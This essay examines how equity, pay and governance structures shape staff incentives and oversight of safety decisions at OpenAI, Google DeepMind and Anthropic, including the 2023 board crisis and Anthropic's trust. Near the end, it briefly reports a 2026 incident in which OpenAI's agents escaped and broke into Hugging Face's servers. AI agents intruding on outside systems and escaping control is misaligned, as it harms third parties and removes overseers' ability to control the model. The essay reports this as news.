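OpenAI could not offer shares while it was only a nonprofit, but it still paid its leading staff well. According to its tax return, it paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016. After creating its for-profit arm in 2019, it gave staff "profit participation units", rights to a share of future profits up to a cap. Any profits above the caps would go to the nonprofit, so reaching them would have left staff with no further financial reason to want growth. The caps were so high that this probably never influenced anyone.

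OpenAI staff sold their units through tender offers. One was pending when most of them signed the letter supporting Altman in 2023. In October 2025, current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion worth at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. OpenAI restructured the same month and replaced the units with ordinary, uncapped stock. The Wall Street Journal calculated that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year.

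Google DeepMind's researchers receive Google salaries and shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet makes most of its money from advertising, so a delayed model usually affects their wealth less than it would at OpenAI or Anthropic. This ought to make it easier for them to argue for caution. But mistakes in AI products can still hurt Alphabet's share price. In February 2023, the company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after Google's chatbot Bard made a factual error in an advertisement.

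DeepMind also pays some people not to work for anyone else. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that the lab was holding some researchers in Britain to non-compete agreements, typically six months for people who worked on its Gemini models and up to a year for senior staff. Californian law bans such agreements, so colleagues there could leave at once. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind staff were contacting him in despair about how to get out. A year is a long time to be away from AI research. The agreements apply equally to someone who wants to join a more careful lab and someone who wants a bigger salary.

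Southern (2026), in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*, reports that in one week in June, Noam Shazeer, who helped lead the work on Gemini, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper of AlphaFold left for Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind*, notes that the lab was losing its lead in model rankings at the time. Google had brought Shazeer back only two years earlier, in a deal with his startup that reportedly cost $2.7 billion, so the money did not keep him for long. It is unclear whether Jumper, who already had a Nobel Prize, moved for Anthropic's mission, its better models or its shares, which were about to go public.

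### The wealth at Anthropic

Anthropic was advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for experienced software engineers in August 2026, according to *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). The average employee's shares were worth far more, at $44 million. Staff held about $232 billion in shares in total at the offer price of $83, according to *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…* (Fore, 2026).

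The average overstates the typical stake, because the earliest employees own so much. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 people hold more than $10 million and about 600 of them more than $100 million. With a staff of 5,300, that would put the typical stake around $10 million, which is less than a quarter of the average but still enough for most people never to need another job.

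Landymore (2026) retold the Axios report of Amodei's doubts about newcomers under the headline *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*, which goes far beyond the original. Landymore makes the fairer point that Amodei left OpenAI partly because he thought it was becoming too commercial, then built a company with the same problem.

If the report is right, the model would predict Amodei's worry. Anthropic doesn't negotiate, and it pays people at the same level alike, so it can't offer less to those who would accept less. Every rise in the share price therefore makes the job more attractive to non-believers without helping the company identify them. Asking candidates how they would feel if the stock went to zero is an attempt to identify them another way.

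### Giving the money away

Anthropic also encourages staff to give their wealth away, and about half take part in a programme that lets them pledge shares to charity. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer ones. At $95 a share, staff had pledged an estimated $23 billion, which would draw about $53 billion in matching shares. Those figures imply that roughly two-thirds of the pledged stock came from employees with the three-for-one match.

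This is a real sacrifice by staff, and also by shareholders. In *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg describes the large expense that the giving creates in the company's accounts. But the giving is evidence of altruism more than of belief in the mission. Someone who thought Anthropic was making the world more dangerous could still pledge half her shares to fight malaria, and might feel a stronger duty to do so.

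The seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Fore puts each founder's stake at about $19.9 billion, so each would keep about $4 billion. The prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled when they will give or to whom. Still, the founders are plausibly sincere. Pollard recounts that Amodei and Jared Kaplan, a fellow founder, first bonded as doctoral students over which charities do the most good.

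Generosity can make a person care more about the share price. When an early employee pledges a share, charity gets four, so each dollar added to the price means four more dollars for causes she cares about. The company has also put 5% of its shares into its own charitable fund. Canelakes calculates that the fund, the staff pledges and the matching shares were together worth about $144 billion on 23 November, excluding the founders' pledge. When a colleague proposes an expensive delay, an altruist may therefore think of the people that money would have helped.

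She would have to be quite confident in the launch for this to justify going ahead. Suppose charities could save one life for every $50,000, which is roughly ten times the cost at today's most effective charities but may be realistic for such a large sum. Then $144 billion would save about 2.9 million people, or 0.036% of the world's population. On these numbers, even a delay that wiped out the entire sum would be worth it if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.036 percentage points. A delay that cut the share price by 5% would need to lower the risk by only 0.002 points. Anyone at Anthropic who puts the danger anywhere near Amodei's own estimates should find charity a poor reason to hurry. But staff can easily check the share price, and they can only guess at the risk of a particular launch.

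### Meta's offers in 2025

In the summer of 2025, Mark Zuckerberg set out to build a "superintelligence" team at Meta by hiring his rivals' researchers, which came close to being an experiment on the motives of staff at all three labs. In June Altman said on his brother's podcast that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, told employees that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few senior people had received offers on that scale.

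Less than two weeks after the podcast, Zuckerberg announced eleven recruits. Seven came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from a startup. The list left out three researchers who had opened OpenAI's Zurich office, whom Meta had hired a few days earlier.

OpenAI's leaders appealed to the company's mission but also relied on pay. Altman told his staff that "missionaries will beat mercenaries", and in the same message said that OpenAI was reviewing pay across its research organisation and that its stock had much more room to grow than Meta's. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote that he felt as if someone had broken into their home and stolen something. In August, The Verge reported that OpenAI was giving about 1,000 researchers and engineers bonuses ranging from hundreds of thousands of dollars to millions.

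Amodei refused to match Meta's offers. He told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that it would be unfair to pay someone ten times as much as an equally good colleague because Zuckerberg had happened to pick that person. He said that Meta was trying to buy alignment with the mission, and that this could not be bought. He also said that many people at Anthropic had turned Meta down, some without agreeing to talk to Zuckerberg.

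These numbers are too small to be strong evidence that Anthropic's culture was better at keeping staff. OpenAI had about 3,000 employees at the time and Anthropic perhaps 1,400. If Anthropic had lost people to Meta at OpenAI's rate, about three of them would have been on Zuckerberg's first list. Even then, there would be about a one in six chance of seeing one or none. The comparison also assumes that Meta tried equally hard to recruit from both labs.

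The bigger difficulty is that staff at the three labs were giving up different things by leaving. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion in September, so its shares roughly tripled in value while Meta was recruiting. OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion in March to $500 billion in October. Nobody could reasonably expect DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, already worth about $2 trillion, to triple in six months. Someone who cared only about money would therefore have been most reluctant to leave Anthropic, as would someone who cared only about its mission.

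An Anthropic researcher whose shares were worth $5 million in March 2025 would have held about $120 million at the 2026 offer price, before allowing for new shares issued in between. Turning down Meta may have been the most profitable decision she ever made. She couldn't have known that when she refused, and her motives depend on what she expected then. But by late July 2025 newspapers were reporting that investors were ready to value Anthropic at $150 billion or more, so she had good reason to hope her shares would rise.

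A fairer test would compare people at the same lab with similar offers and different amounts of stock. If recent hires with few shares refused Meta as often as colleagues with large holdings, money would be a poor explanation for the refusals. Nobody has published such a comparison. Zaremba's refusal in 2015 is easier to interpret than any from 2025, because OpenAI was then a nonprofit with no shares to give him.

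### OpenAI's threat to vested shares

Shares normally vest over several years, meaning that an employee earns them gradually by staying. Once they have vested, they are hers, and she should be able to leave and say what she likes. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise, and that those who refused could lose all their vested equity.

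Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. He said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. It is hard to find a more convincing act by an employee of any of the three labs, because he stood to lose so much and gained only the freedom to speak.

After Vox published the story, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents with his signature that granted the power to cancel units. It also published correspondence in which OpenAI gave departing employees only a week to decide and pressed those who hesitated. Altman may have signed the documents without reading them closely, which would make him careless rather than dishonest. But someone at the company was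 using them.

Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, and released most of them from the promise. But the documents still let it exclude people from tender offers, and units that nobody can sell are worth little in practice. In June OpenAI said that former staff could take part in tender offers on the same terms as current staff.

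The threat put pressure on staff even though OpenAI never carried it out. Nobody knows how many people signed, or what they would otherwise have said. The pressure must have been greatest on those who had joined early for the mission, since they had had the most time to earn units.

Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged on LessWrong that some severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms and said the company would not enforce them. Anthropic is not known to have threatened anyone's vested shares. It is unknown whether DeepMind has used such terms.

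### Who is freer to object

Suppose two engineers at a lab both think that next month's launch is unsafe. One joined years ago and is rich, while the other joined last spring and has $10 million in unvested shares. If speaking up carries a 10% chance of dismissal, it costs the newcomer $1 million on average, not counting her salary. The first engineer could lose her job and still live comfortably for the rest of her life.

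Whether the rich engineer is freer than the newcomer depends on how much of her money is still in company shares. At Anthropic, Fore reports, staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results. An employee with the average stake of $44 million who sold all she could that day would still have almost $40 million in the company. If a delayed launch took 5% off the share price, she would lose about $2 million, twice the newcomer's expected loss from being dismissed. Her manager can't take her shares away, but she would lose money by winning the argument for a delay. An employee who had sold everything wouldn't have to worry about dismissal or the share price.

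Some highly paid people do object. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) describes a small group of elite researchers at OpenAI and other labs who publicly challenge their executives and have complicated the labs' dealings with the US government. Wealth may make these researchers more willing to speak out, but the labs would also struggle to replace them, which could explain both their pay and their confidence. Executives might listen less to an equally wealthy marketing manager who was easier to replace.

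If both engineers object, the newcomer's objection is better evidence of belief, because she risks more of what she needs. If both keep quiet, the newcomer might just be afraid. The rich engineer's silence is harder to excuse. She may have decided that the launch is safe after all, stopped caring, or become too comfortable to want a fight. She could also retire, giving up very little and leaving the newcomer to object alone.

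Wealth can protect a belief that an employee already holds, if the company can't take the wealth away and its value no longer depends on the share price. It can't create the belief, and it removes one ordinary reason to work, so a rich employee who stays needs another motive. For some that will be the mission, and for others it will be status, interesting problems or a still larger fortune. An employee whose money is mostly in company stock also has a strong reason to conclude that a launch is safe, and may do so sincerely.

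## Boards, trusts and the parent company

Employees whose fortunes depend on a launch are poor judges of whether it is safe. One remedy is to let people who own no shares make the final decision, and each lab has at some point promised a version of this. OpenAI put a nonprofit board above its business, DeepMind's founders got Google to promise an ethics board, and Anthropic set up a trust. Only OpenAI's directors are known to have used their power against a chief executive, and they gave in within five days.

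### Five days in November 2023

Until 2025 OpenAI's nonprofit completely controlled the business. The nonprofit's directors owed their duty to the mission, and OpenAI warned investors to think of their money as something like a donation. In November 2023 the six directors were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Any four could dismiss Altman without anyone else's approval.

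Sutskever told the three outside directors that Altman was not "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI", according to extracts from Hao's reporting in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* The directors had also discovered that Altman had kept things from them, including a breach of the rules of the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body with Microsoft that reviewed models before release.

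On Friday 17 November the four dismissed Altman by video call, removed Brockman as chair and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave no examples. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, found out minutes before the public. Sutskever told a staff meeting that the board had done its duty to the nonprofit's mission. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned that night.

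On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that Altman's firing had nothing to do with wrongdoing or the company's safety practices. Investors and executives pressed the directors to resign by late afternoon, but the directors let the deadline pass. On Sunday Altman came to the office with a guest badge to negotiate his return. The directors instead hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch who had publicly favoured slowing AI down. A few hours later Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group there.

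By Monday morning, about 500 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless he and Brockman returned and every director resigned. By evening, more than 700 had signed. Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, and wrote publicly that he regretted his part in the board's actions. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board of three, with D'Angelo the only director to keep a seat.

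*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety. The two are hard to separate, because outside directors learn about a product's safety mostly from the chief executive and can't oversee it if they can't believe him. Still, the directors were not vetoing a particular launch, so the episode shows whether they could use their strongest power at all, but less about whether they would have used it to stop something profitable.

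### Why 700 people signed

People have explained the letter in at least four ways, and each explanation predicts something slightly different.

| Reading | What it predicts | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loyalty to Altman | People who distrusted him refuse to sign | Staff demanded his return by name | Sutskever and Murati signed |
| Belief in the mission | Staff resist giving a technology giant control of AGI | Signatories accused the directors of lacking "care for our mission" | They threatened to join Microsoft |
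| The pending share sale | Staff with vested shares sign more often than newcomers | The sale valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times its value early that year | Newcomers signed in large numbers |
| Fear of collapse | People sign faster as others sign, whatever they think of Altman | Signatures rose from about 500 to over 700 in a day | The first 500 signed before they could be sure of the rest |

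So many OpenAI employees signed the letter that no one's motives can be inferred from their signature. At most 70 of the 770 staff didn't sign. For any trait that half the staff had, such as believing in the mission, at least 315 of the 385 people with the trait (more than 80%) signed, and so did at least 315 of the 385 without it.

The share sale probably explains only some of the signatures. OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023, so at least 395 of the 770 had joined since then. At least 325 of those newcomers signed, making up nearly half of the signatures. New staff at a startup usually wait a year before any of their equity vests, so these employees probably had nothing to sell. They did hold grants that would become worthless if OpenAI collapsed, so they may still have signed for financial reasons. Hao reports that some employees feared losing the chance to sell millions of dollars'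 worth of equity, and longer-serving staff had the most reason to organise the letter.

Loyalty can't explain why Sutskever and Murati signed. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman. He later testified that he had written a 52-page memo against Altman for the outside directors, and that most of its evidence came from Murati. Fear of collapse fits Hao's account of Sutskever much better, in which he began pleading with the other directors to reconsider once OpenAI looked likely to break up.

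An employee who expects to be left behind alone has a reason to sign when her colleagues do, whether or not she likes the man they want back. Fear of collapse is therefore probably the best explanation for how many people signed the letter and how quickly, while loyalty and money may explain who started it. The explanation that employees signed for the sake of the mission is the hardest to test because it is compatible with all the others. An employee who sincerely thought humanity needed OpenAI to hold together would have done exactly what her colleagues did.

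Employees who signed the letter risked very little, because Microsoft had promised to hire everyone and match their pay. Business Insider reported a few weeks later that few staff wanted to work at Microsoft and that some had felt pressed to sign. Judged by what the signers risked, the letter is much weaker evidence of belief than the number of signatures suggests.

The signatories also complained that the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The directors were right in principle, because a nonprofit that exists for humanity's benefit might have to sacrifice its own business. But destroying OpenAI that weekend would not have stopped the work, because Microsoft already had a licence to its technology and was offering jobs to its staff. The directors could choose between having Altman at OpenAI under a nonprofit board and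 having him at Microsoft without one.

The directors might have kept more of the staff if they had explained themselves. Toner gave detailed reasons in a podcast in May 2024, but by then it was six months too late to matter. Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way, a serious misjudgement given that he had spent years giving them speeches. The directors had the legal authority they needed, but not a staff willing to work for the chief executive they had chosen.

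### The nonprofit after 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would hold shares and run charitable programmes but no longer control the business. OpenAI first had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. In May 2025, after talks with them, OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control, and it completed the restructuring that October.

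The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. Under the agreement with California, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. These provisions are more specific than anything the directors had in 2023, when dismissing Altman was almost their only effective threat.

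Many of the same people sit on both boards, which weakens this arrangement. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, thinks the settlement is better than the earlier proposals but told Stokel-Walker that with overlapping boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and serves only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and observes the commercial board without a vote. Altman or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee has to step in if it disagrees. The committee is not known to have halted a release. OpenAI has paused some training runs, but it is not known whether the committee was involved.

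Musk sued to enforce OpenAI's original mission from outside, arguing that its leaders had taken his donations for a charity and turned it into a business. In May 2026, after a trial in Oakland, the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding. Musk said he would appeal. The verdict did not settle whether anyone had broken a promise, so staff on either side got little from it beyond the emails. The two attorneys general won far more for the nonprofit by negotiating than Musk did by suing, because OpenAI needed them not to object.

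### Companies that foundations own

OpenAI now looks a little like Carlsberg or Novo Nordisk, Danish companies controlled by charitable foundations. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, and his colleagues found that foundation-owned Danish companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other Danish companies. Campaigners for foundation ownership often say that such companies are six times as likely as others to last 40 years.

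Selection probably explains some of the difference. Founders usually have to build a solid business before leaving it to a foundation, so fragile startups rarely enter the group. Survival is also the wrong measure for an AI lab, because OpenAI's directors might one day have to give up the company's best product, whereas a Danish foundation typically wants its company to last forever. The brewers and drug makers in these studies also weren't racing rivals to build a technology that their own founders thought might kill everyone.

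A narrower result may apply better here. Henry Hansmann and Thomsen studied 113 foundation-owned Danish companies between 2003 and 2008 and found that they performed better financially when there was more distance between the foundation and the company, such as when fewer people sat on both boards. This may be because separate directors judge managers more objectively. If so, OpenAI's overlapping boards are a handicap even leaving safety aside. But Hansmann and Thomsen measured profits, and a director who is good at pushing managers for higher profits isn't necessarily good at making them forgo profits for safety.

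### DeepMind's missing board

Google never published a list of members for the ethics board it had promised DeepMind's founders. According to Parmy Olson's book *Supremacy* (2024), the board met once, in 2015, at the headquarters of Musk's company SpaceX. Musk attended, and within months he was helping to found OpenAI. This was a bad result for Hassabis, who had wanted oversight without a race between AI labs.

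DeepMind's leaders then asked for legal independence. Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that they had sought a structure like a nonprofit's, arguing that one company shouldn't control such powerful AI. They told employees about the plan at a retreat in Scotland in 2017. In 2021 they told staff that Google had ended the talks, and that a council made up mostly of Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

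Google had a clear financial reason to refuse. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion that the lab owed it. Few owners would pay that much and then give up control, and DeepMind's leaders had no other source of money on that scale. They could have resigned together, as OpenAI's staff later threatened to do, but nobody has reported that they tried.

One outside body had a small but real role. In 2016 DeepMind appointed independent reviewers for its health business, which handled British patients' records. They published critical reports, and in 2018 they advised the lab to entrench its separation from Alphabet, but they had no power to make this happen. Later that year Google took over the health team and the panel closed.

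Google arguably protected DeepMind's research from the market. AlphaFold took years to build, and DeepMind gave away its protein structure predictions. A startup that had to show investors revenue every quarter might have dropped the project. DeepMind's researchers had this freedom from market pressure for about nine years, longer than OpenAI went without outside investors. Independence might not have served them better, since OpenAI was independent and started selling its models sooner.

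But DeepMind's researchers had this freedom only as long as Google didn't need them for something else. When Google needed a competitor to ChatGPT in 2023, it merged the lab with Google Brain, and no trustee or outside director had to approve. Hassabis became head of the combined lab, so in one sense the founders gained influence, and he may be able to argue for caution more effectively there than from a small institute in London. Google's funding had once shielded the lab from commercial pressure, but two years after the merger the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying some papers on generative AI for six months to protect its lead.

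Both views seem right about different periods. For nine years, Google's ownership meant that DeepMind didn't need to defend its mission, and it failed to build any defence that would work afterwards. Hassabis might persuade Alphabet's leaders to give up a profitable decision for the sake of the mission, but nobody inside the lab is known to have the right to overrule them.

### Anthropic's trust

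Anthropic's founders wanted a check on the company that investors didn't control. The company announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023, two months before OpenAI's crisis. The trust has places for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. It elects and removes directors through a special Class T share. Anthropic phased in this power based on time and the amount of money it had raised.

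Since the listing in November 2026, the trust has had the right to fill four of the seven seats. The seven founders choose the other three through a second special share, Class F, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders would keep this control even after giving away nearly all their stock. If most of the founders can't agree, their votes follow those of the public shareholders.

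凤凰网's summary of a TechCrunch report describes a rule for one of the trust's four seats. If the trust nominates someone for this "designated" seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and let employees vote on the decision.

| Seats | Who fills them | What can change the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three | The founders | A split among the founders, which lets public shareholders decide |
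| Three | The trust | The end of the trust |
| One "designated" seat | The trust | A refusal by the nominating committee, followed by a staff vote |

If the founders wanted to release a model that the trustees thought was dangerous, the trustees couldn't forbid it. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic states in its prospectus that the trustees have no authority over strategy or day-to-day management. They would need four directors to vote against the release. If the designated director sided with the founders, the trustees could try to replace her, and the nominating committee could ask the staff. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The founders and the staff together can therefore prevent the trust from getting its majority, as Mowshowitz concluded from the filing.

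The trustees' other powers are not entirely clear. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. The pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found that before the listing Anthropic had to give the trust advance notice of certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. That notice would give the trustees time to act through their directors, and may be what the Journal meant by blocking. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement that the board decide whether to release a dangerous model.

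The trust is hard to abolish. Ordinary shareholders can end it only with 85% of their votes, according to 凤凰网. The trust can also wind itself up with the board's approval. The share counts Lichtenberg reports imply that the founders own about a tenth of the company in ordinary shares. If those count towards the 85%, the founders would need few allies to save the trust, at least until they give most of their shares away. The founders can give up their own control of the company ten years after the listing, and they lose it if fewer than three of them remain. In either case, the trust would become the strongest power in the company.

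### Whether the trust has ever said no

Nobody has reported the trust opposing Anthropic's management. Trustees don't have to publish their advice, so they may have won arguments in private. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The board had to consult the trustees first, and no objection from them has become public.

The trustees don't seem to have been preparing for a confrontation. According to loops, they have had four directors on the board for only about a month, between Vas Narasimhan's appointment in April 2026 and Jay Kreps's resignation in May. They had not replaced Kreps by late October, which left three directors from the trust and three others. Under the rules before the listing, Dario Amodei could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. Finding a good director for a company about to go public may simply take a long time, but trustees who expected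 to need their majority would presumably have hurried.

Trustees also have relationships with the company. In August the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that he was lenient as a trustee in the hope of a job. Still, a trustee who might like to work at Anthropic has something to lose by opposing its leaders, even if he owns no shares. The four trustees in October came from global health, national security, central banking and physics. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety one. Christiano, one of the original trustees, did have a background in AI safety, but he left in 2024 and now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation.

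Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". OpenAI's outside directors had enough character to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but he returned because the staff wouldn't accept his dismissal. Anthropic trustees who tried something similar would face employees who hear from Amodei every two weeks and may never have met a trustee.

The vote on the designated seat at least makes this problem visible. Trustees who know that employees may have to approve their choice have a reason to explain it beforehand. A ballot could also be fairer than a letter, particularly if it is secret, because employees would not have to worry about what colleagues thought if they didn't sign. And if the trustees won, the founders could hardly claim to have the company's support.

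The founders designed the trust to keep money out of the decision, but the vote brings it back in, because a delay that the trustees thought essential could cost the voters a lot of money. Many of the voters would also be recent recruits. If enough of them believe in the mission, they may side with the trustees against their own financial interests, which would give the trust real power. Otherwise, the trustees could still lose the vote, even with every legal right that OpenAI's directors had.

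## Protest, resignation and dismissal

Anthropic's staff may one day vote on who controls the company's board. For now, employees who disagree with their leaders can argue or leave, as staff at all three labs always have. The people most likely to argue are often the first to leave, so a lab can lose its critics without addressing their objections.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman described this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its customers or members can leave ("exit") or complain ("voice"). Hirschman had seen Nigeria's railway stay inefficient even though lorries were taking its business, whereas economists had mostly assumed that exit would force a failing organisation to improve. The customers who cared most about good service, and who would have complained loudest, switched to lorries first, so the railway's managers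 faced less pressure after they left.

Loyalty delays exit, because a loyal member who could leave stays for a while and tries to put things right. Hirschman thought voice worked best when people could leave but were reluctant to, since managers can ignore someone who has nowhere to go and have no time to respond to someone who leaves at once.

AI researchers can leave unusually easily because they can move to a rival that pays as well and has a similar mission. In the earlier example, 60 of a lab's 100 engineers would refuse to work on a reckless launch if each could count on 30 colleagues to do the same. If half of the 60 move to a rival, each of the 30 who remain can count on only 29 others, so nobody refuses. Those who left may do more good at the rival, as Anthropic's founders expected to, but that doesn't help the lab they left.

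Hirschman also discussed harms that people can't escape by leaving. An official who resigns over a war, for example, still lives in the country that is fighting it. He was thinking of the American officials who stayed in their posts during the Vietnam War, and he noticed that the worse things got, the more important it could seem to stay. Colleagues often tolerated the dissenters among them by treating dissent as their role. President Johnson, who continued the bombing, greeted one doubter at a meeting as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". A researcher who expects AI to cause a catastrophe is in a similar position, because resigning doesn't take her out of danger.

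### Departures from OpenAI

Dario Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020, and Anthropic's other founders left around the same time. OpenAI lost many of the people who had argued hardest for caution. Some who remained may have been relieved, given that a former executive compared the safety team to a priesthood. When the board dismissed Altman three years later, several people who might have defended its decision to the staff were running Anthropic.

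Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's long-term alignment research with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so people inside the company could check his complaint. OpenAI dissolved the team, and within two weeks Leike was doing similar work at Anthropic. He gave up much less than Kokotajlo, who had risked most of his family's wealth, so his resignation is weaker evidence that he was willing to make sacrifices. But outsiders can learn more about OpenAI from his complaint than from a general statement of disappointment.

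In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune that the number of people at OpenAI working on the long-term safety of AGI had fallen from about 30 to 16. He described this as people "individually giving up". At the company's usual exit rate, about five of the 30 would have left in a year. Kokotajlo was a critic, and some of the roughly 14 who left the group may have moved to other work or quit for ordinary reasons. Still, departures concentrated in one group are better evidence of a problem than the same number spread across the company.

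That September OpenAI created a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam to keep projects and culture across the company in line with its mission. In February 2026 the newsletter Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team and reassigned its six or seven members. Achiam became chief futurist. OpenAI called the team a support function and the change a routine reorganisation. It is hard to conclude much from this, because such a small team could not have kept thousands of people aligned with the mission, and some companies create such teams so that other staff can stop worrying about the subject. But staff lost one of the few places where they could take a complaint about the mission rather than a particular model.

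Unease at OpenAI extended beyond the safety teams. Zoë Hitzig, an economist, resigned in February 2026 over the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics hardware work, resigned in March over its agreement with the Pentagon.

David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied OpenAI's major launches, resigned that autumn and published an essay in The Atlantic. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) gives extracts. He argued that iterative deployment "guarantees periodic failures", because the company looks for problems and then fixes them, and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI labs to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection against human error. He wrote that in three and a half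 years he had never met a colleague who had worked on making planes or reactors safe.

Robinson considered staying to fight for changes in staffing and culture, but wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to discuss big changes. Hirschman treated voice as something that takes time and effort, and the people at OpenAI with the most relevant knowledge apparently had little of either to spare. Robinson had also become one of the longest-serving people at OpenAI. The growth and exit rates estimated earlier imply that only about 3% of the staff had been there as long.

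OpenAI replied that it was strengthening security and monitoring, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that nothing has changed, but Robinson's complaint was about people rather than procedures. Robinson, who spent years writing OpenAI's safety reports, concluded that much of the pressure for safety has to come from outside the company.

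### A president backs down and three researchers lose their jobs

OpenAI employees have also won a dispute while staying at the company. On 1 June 2026 Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, showed them a draft blog post about AI policy and politics. Brockman, the company's president, was a major donor to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes many state laws on AI. In the dispute that followed, employees got Brockman to give way. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reconstructs the dispute from internal Slack messages.

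The episode is evidence that speaking up could still work at OpenAI, even against one of its most powerful people. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Brockman was running the company day to day by August. But the argument was about politics rather than a model the company wanted to sell, so giving way probably hurt the company less than delaying a launch would have.

Four months later OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the July escape, when OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager, had helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. All three had posted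 regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

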